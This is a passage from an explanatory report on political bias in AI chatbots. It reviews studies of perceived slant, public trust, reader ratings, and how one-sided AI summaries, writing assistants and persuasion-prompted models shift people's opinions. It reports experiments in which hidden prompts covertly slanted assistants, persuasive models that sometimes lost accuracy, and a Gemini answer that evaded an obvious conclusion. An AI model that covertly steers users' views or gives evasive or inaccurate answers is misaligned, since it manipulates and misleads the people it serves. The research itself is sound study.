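### Facts that look partisan

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think their readers mistook accurate facts for slant, because they chose questions about competing values and members of both parties perceived the slant. That defence is reasonable for a question such as whether to abolish the death penalty, but it wouldn't apply to questions about vaccines or the causes of climate change. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. He thought readers might perceive bias even in an answer that announced it was giving the facts.

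The opposite mistake is to seem neutral by refusing to state an obvious conclusion. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the decision to the user. Google quickly fixed the problem. A developer who trained only for low perceived slant could produce more such answers, because an answer without a conclusion gives partisans little to object to.

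Perceived bias can change even when the model stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Each person discussed the belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the discussion, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

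Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. People who got the strongest warning changed their beliefs 28% less than those who got none, and argued more with the model. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general. A politician who calls a model biased could therefore lower its ratings even if its answers stay the same, and make people less receptive to accurate answers.

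### Distrust and use

Most Americans say they don't trust AI on politics. In The Center Square's *Poll* of June 2026, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans get and trust political information*, reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people in which only 12% trusted political information from chatbots at least most of the time, and more than half almost never did. By comparison, 20% trusted political information from social media at least most of the time, and 37% trusted it from traditional media.

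Democrats and Republicans barely differ in how much they trust chatbots on politics. In Shin's survey, about one in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents trusted chatbots for political information, whereas Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to trust traditional media. Westwood told Schaul that both parties distrust AI's neutrality and keep it "at arm's length from their votes". Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) supports the claim about votes. In its March survey of 1,000 adults, 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, including 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans.

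Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics or news vary with the question:

- About two in ten of the people in Shin's survey had got political information from a chatbot in the past week.
- In the Verasight survey, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 24% used them to check claims they had seen or heard.
- Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 49% of adults used chatbots and 13% got news from them.
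- A March survey by Westwood's lab, which Schaul cites, found that nearly half of Americans at least occasionally used AI for news.
- In May, 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

Pew Research Center also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Many people may therefore read a model's account of a political subject without choosing to ask a chatbot.

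People who distrust chatbots in general don't necessarily notice a slanted answer when they read one, and many of them don't use chatbots. In Pew Research Center's survey, 45% of non-users gave distrust of the information as a major reason for not using them. Among users, 58% thought chatbots helped them to be informed and 10% thought they hurt.

Interviews also suggest that the people who read the most AI answers may be among the least suspicious of them. In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation spoke to more than 50 people in the United States and India who used AI regularly and followed the news. It found "a general trust of AI chatbots alongside a general distrust of news media". The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative advocacy group that campaigns against what it sees as left-wing bias in technology, cites this as evidence that users don't recognise slant,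 but the interviews didn't test whether people could identify a slanted answer. In an experiment with news stories, *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* found that readers trusted human journalists more than AI ones but saw the AI ones as less biased.

### Should readers set the standard?

The best argument for reader ratings is that no one has a neutral scale for questions of value. A company that grades its own model has a conflict of interest, and a judge model can't simply replace readers. In the 2025 study, models could write more neutrally when told to, but they were poor at predicting which answers people would consider biased. Ratings also measure perceived bias, which matters in itself because an assistant that half the country considers hostile can't serve as a shared source of information.

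In Stray and colleagues' study, approval was correlated with trust in the model and willingness to use it again. Balanced answers also put off fewer readers, with 4% giving them a very low average rating, compared with 14% for one-sided answers.

Stray and colleagues expect ratings from opposing sides to encourage accuracy also, because each side will object to the other's misleading arguments. Each side would plausibly object to omissions too. For example, a supporter of the death penalty is more likely than an opponent to notice that an answer leaves out victims' families. But the ratings help only if developers keep each side's scores separate. In an overall average, a large group's approval of a slanted answer could hide a smaller group's objections.

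Reader ratings shouldn't be the only standard, because an answer that both sides approve of can still get a fact wrong, and either side can reject an accurate one. According to the Hoover Institution, Westwood has called political neutrality "a moving target" because perceptions of it vary with the reader's ideology and the topic. If approval were the only goal, a model's answers would have to change with those perceptions, even when the perceptions shifted for reasons unrelated to the answers.

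Reader ratings work better for checking answers to questions of value, after experts have checked the facts. Developers should also measure which arguments an answer includes and how much space each gets, since readers can't easily tell what was left out. They could improve the ratings by having people rate an answer, showing them the main arguments on each side, and having them rate it again. If the second rating were much lower, the answer would have seemed fair only because readers didn't know what was missing.

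## Do one-sided explanations change opinions?

Readers who don't notice a slant can't correct for it. The slant may still have little effect on their opinions, because many people have already heard the main arguments about a subject such as the death penalty. Most experiments on this question use models that researchers have deliberately slanted, and few test the default slant that ordinary users see.

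### Two events from American history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a default lean's effect on opinions. In the study, 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, when students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

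Each person read both summaries in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. All four versions were factually accurate.

Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether teachers should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). In the table, *d* is the difference from Wikipedia divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's opinions vary:

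| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The default version moved opinions half as far as the deliberately liberal one, and about as far as the conservative one moved them in the other direction. But the default version's effect was small (*d* = 0.14). If you picked one reader of the default version and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would have the more liberal opinion about 54% of the time. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates it, because both averages are roughly halfway between "moderate" (3) and "somewhat liberal" (4).

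The result also weakens when liberals, moderates and conservatives are analysed separately. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, and the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default version had no significant effect on any group, partly because each group is smaller than the full sample. If the groups were equal in size and the true effect was the same in each, each test would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. However, a Bayesian analysis by Shu and colleagues, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, moderately favoured no effect in each group. The overall finding is therefore less secure than its statistical significance suggests.

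Wikipedia served only as a point of comparison and may not be neutral. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) write in *Generating the Past*, which appears to describe the same experiment, that they don't believe any source can be unbiased. If the Wikipedia articles were slightly unsympathetic to the strikers and students, even a fair summary would have seemed to push readers to the left.

The choice of events also matters. Both were left-wing protests, so a sympathetic account would favour the left. A sympathetic account of a tax revolt might favour the right. When Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, it again tended towards liberal framing. But they only analysed the text of those summaries, and showed readers only the summaries of the two original events.

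### Learning more from a slanted text

Karell and colleagues also found that people remembered more from GPT-4o's default summaries than from Wikipedia when tested on facts that appeared in every version (*d* = 0.48). An earlier experiment with 193 people found the same advantage for ChatGPT over a blog post by experts, though the researchers had told ChatGPT which facts to include. The AI summaries had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may explain the difference.

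The liberal and conservative versions also improved recall. A slanted summary can therefore teach someone more facts than an encyclopedia does while also shifting their opinion, and a knowledge test would measure only the learning.

The AI versions' clearer writing also complicates the comparison with Wikipedia, since framing may influence readers more when they understand and remember the text. But clarity can't explain the direction in which opinions shifted. Readers of the conservative version remembered slightly more than readers of the other two AI versions, and their opinions moved to the right.

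### Writing with a biased assistant

Models also suggest words to people who are writing about a contested topic. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions that made it favour one side.

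In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone and 26% of those with the critical assistant. The two assistants' effects on opinion were *d* = 0.22 and 0.19. Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

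Jakesch and colleagues called this influence "latent persuasion" because writers may not notice it. However, the researchers deliberately made the assistant favor one side, so its bias wasn't latent in the sense of being a default that nobody asked for.

Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote alone, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

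About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none, yet their opinions were also closer to the model's. This is surprising, because people who reject suggestions probably disagree with them more often than average. In the 2023 experiment, people whose views differed from the assistant's accepted fewer of its words.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so it could track how each person's opinion changed. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. Their opinions again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's didn't. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who got AI suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

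The half-point shift shouldn't be applied to explanations, because writing an argument in your own name may commit you to it in a way that reading one doesn't. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may infer their attitudes from what they have written. Reading an answer is more like what the group given a list did, and the weaker effect in that group suggests that reading alone changes opinions less.

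### Search and chat

An explanation can also become one-sided because of what people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared a chat system with a conventional search engine by asking 115 Americans to research universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 favoured the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral.

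Chat users asked more questions that favoured their existing views than search users did. One participant wrote, "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." On the researchers' measure, the tilt towards a person's existing view was 15% to 16% with chat and 1.5% with search. But people's opinions changed no more with chat than with search, and their essays were no more one-sided. The main sign of polarisation came afterwards, when the researchers showed everyone two new articles. The gap between how much people agreed with the article on their own side and how much they agreed with the other was wider among chat users.

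A second experiment added chat systems that used slanted documents and instructions. When the system favoured users' views, the tilt in users' questions rose to 43%, and their opinions hardened by 0.27 points on a six-point scale. The average change with the neutral system was zero, but the difference between the two systems just missed statistical significance. A system slanted against users' views had little effect on their opinions or questions. People didn't see the system that favoured their views as significantly more biased than the neutral one, much as readers in other studies overlooked a slant in their own favour. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign everyone at the same time.

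These systems are now old, and the samples were small. In the nearest later test, *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people, most of them in South Africa, researched topics such as school uniforms with either a search engine or GPT-5 mini. In each group, about two-thirds kept the same opinion and roughly one in six held theirs more strongly afterwards. The groups also listed similar numbers of new arguments. These results offer some reassurance that chat doesn't inherently polarise people, but the study isn't a replication of the earlier finding, because the researchers didn't measure whether people's questions were one-sided.

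Search engines now often put an AI summary above their results, so people can get a one-sided answer without using a chatbot. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Each page had a summary that stressed benefits, a summary that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for related policies moved significantly only after summaries that stressed harms. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle.

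### When a model has instructions to persuade

The largest effects come from experiments in which a model has instructions to change someone's mind. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who had seen no warning about GPT-4.1 lowered their agreement with a mistaken economic belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.84 standard deviations. That is six times the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries:

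| Experiment | Source of the slant | What people did | Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | The model's default | Read two summaries | Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Hidden instructions | Wrote with suggestions | Writing alone | About 0.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Researchers' choice of stance | Read a search page | A page with no summary | About 0.25 |
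| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Instructions to persuade | Had a three-round conversation | The same people beforehand | 0.84 |

The 0.84 figure can't be applied to ordinary explanations. GPT-4.1 tailored its arguments to each person's belief and could answer objections, while a slanted summary does neither. GPT-4.1 also argued for positions that experts supported, whereas no expert consensus can settle whether the state should execute murderers.

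The way DiGiuseppe and Robison measured the change also makes it look larger. They included only people who held the mistaken belief at least moderately, and such people tend to give a less extreme answer the second time even if nothing has happened to change their minds. Because everyone had a conversation, the experiment can't show how much of the 1.20 points was due to this tendency. The tendency doesn't undermine the comparison between different warnings, which the experiment was designed to make.

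*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which models were most persuasive when instructed to give replies dense with information. Greater persuasiveness sometimes came with lower accuracy. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of an accurate explanation that gives one side more space.

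Models can change people's opinions without being told to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed public policy, and the rest discussed travel. After conversations about US policy, opinions had moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That average counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show whether the models pushed people towards one side. The shifts were modest compared with those in experiments on deliberate persuasion.

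Some of this influence may be welcome. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift in opinion with the shift in earlier "deliberative polls", in which ordinary citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and debated one another. The two sets of shifts were positively related, so people may have changed their minds partly because they learned something. Unlike the polls, however, the conversations didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The six models had statistically similar effects, which is weak evidence that their differing slants were not the main cause.

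One-sided explanations could change opinions more than deliberate persuasion does. People who know that a model's output is meant to persuade them have more reason to argue back than people who have only asked for the facts.

### Warnings and labels

Williams-Ceci's team expected people to resist biased suggestions if they knew about the bias. In the second writing experiment, they warned some participants before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. Science News reports that a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's "can make mistakes" didn't reduce it either.

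Warnings reduced persuasion more in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but did not eliminate it. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34% abandoned it after a conversation with no warning and 22% after the strongest warning. Most of the conversation's average effect remained. The strongest warning said the model favoured the opposing party, which gives people a stronger motive to resist than a general notice about bias. It also came before an open argument, where people had claims to dispute, whereas someone who accepts a writing assistant's ending to a sentence may never treat it as a claim.

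The wording of a warning can matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people how reliable an AI system's medical recommendations were, giving the same information as either its accuracy or its risk of error. These are equivalence frames, like the lives saved and lives lost in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. People who read about the risk of error were less likely to follow bad recommendations and pick up the system's bias. This result may not extend to selective explanations of topics like abortion law, which aren't wrong in the way a medical recommendation can be.

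Recognising a slant may not stop it from changing people's opinions either. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* also describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan models shifted people's policy opinions and their choices about a budget. People who recognised the bias had little protection from it.

A label that says only "AI-generated" is even weaker. Karell and colleagues told half their participants whether a person or an AI had written the summaries, and this made no significant difference to how much the participants remembered. The researchers didn't report whether it changed the effect on opinions.

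A general warning doesn't tell readers what an explanation left out. Adding the missing argument would probably help more, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Fading and repetition

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) has better evidence on longer-term effects. In a pilot that began in July 2026, researchers randomly assigned 4,423 users of a chat platform to one of two hidden prompts, which affected only conversations about social media. Under the first, the model was supposed to make the case that these platforms are good for people's mental health. Under the second, it was supposed to give a balanced account.

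While the prompts were active, people with the slanted prompt were 0.17 standard deviations closer to its position. About three weeks later, the difference was 0.10. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the prompts, it was 0.03 and no longer significant. For most of that time, though, people who had used the slanted version remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A slanted account may therefore affect what people think experts believe for longer than it affects their own opinions.

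In the main experiment, on universal basic income, people used a chatbot for eight weeks instead of reading one text in a survey, so it is the best evidence so far against large effects from ordinary use. But a hidden prompt can affect the chatbot's answers only when its subject comes up, and a person may rarely ask about basic income.

Karell calls the effects of the history summaries "modest" in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), but says they "could compound" if someone often uses chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each week of use adds an effect *a*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives to the next week. The total then approaches

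$$\frac{a}{1-r}$$

The fall from 0.17 to 0.10 in three weeks implies that about 84% of the effect survived each week. If each week of use added 0.02 standard deviations, the total effect would level off at about 0.125 and stay there for as long as people kept using the model. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a default lean adds each week, and hearing the same argument a tenth time may add nothing.

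Even a small effect could matter if it reached enough people. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That assumes that a shift on an opinion scale becomes a change of vote and that the model pushes everyone the same way, whereas a model that adapts to each user's politics would push users in different directions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more sceptical, predicting that most people will continue to follow little political news and that AI will struggle to produce lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion. The pilot's results fit this view better, but no one has tested either prediction against a model's ordinary answers on many subjects over several months.

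### Testing two-sided answers

Nobody has shown whether a two-sided answer would remove the effect of a default lean. Shu and colleagues had no balanced version. The social media pilot did, but compared it only with a deliberately slanted one. A good experiment would measure people's opinions on perhaps 20 contested topics, wait two weeks, and then randomly give each person one of four kinds of answer:

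1. The model's ordinary answer to a neutral question.
2. A balanced answer, with equal space for each side, that supporters and opponents had rated as equally fair.
3. An answer with the same arguments as the balanced one, but with the order and division of space found in the ordinary answer.
4. An answer about an unrelated subject.

The difference between the ordinary and balanced answers would show the effect of the lean. If the third answer changed opinions as much as the ordinary one, mentioning both sides wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to equalise emphasis too. Comparing the balanced and unrelated answers would show how much opinions change simply because people have learned about the subject, which isn't necessarily a fault.

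All the answers should be equally long and easy to read, since clarity could affect the result. The researchers should use several answers per topic, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one text. They should give some people a single answer and others a new one every week for three months. They should then ask both groups for their opinions immediately, one month later and three months later.

If the model's default explanation shifts opinions by 0.14 standard deviations and a balanced one shifts them half as much, the experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to detect the difference, though measuring opinions beforehand would reduce that number. The experiment would be easier to justify ethically than covert persuasion, because nobody would receive an answer more slanted than the one the model already gives.
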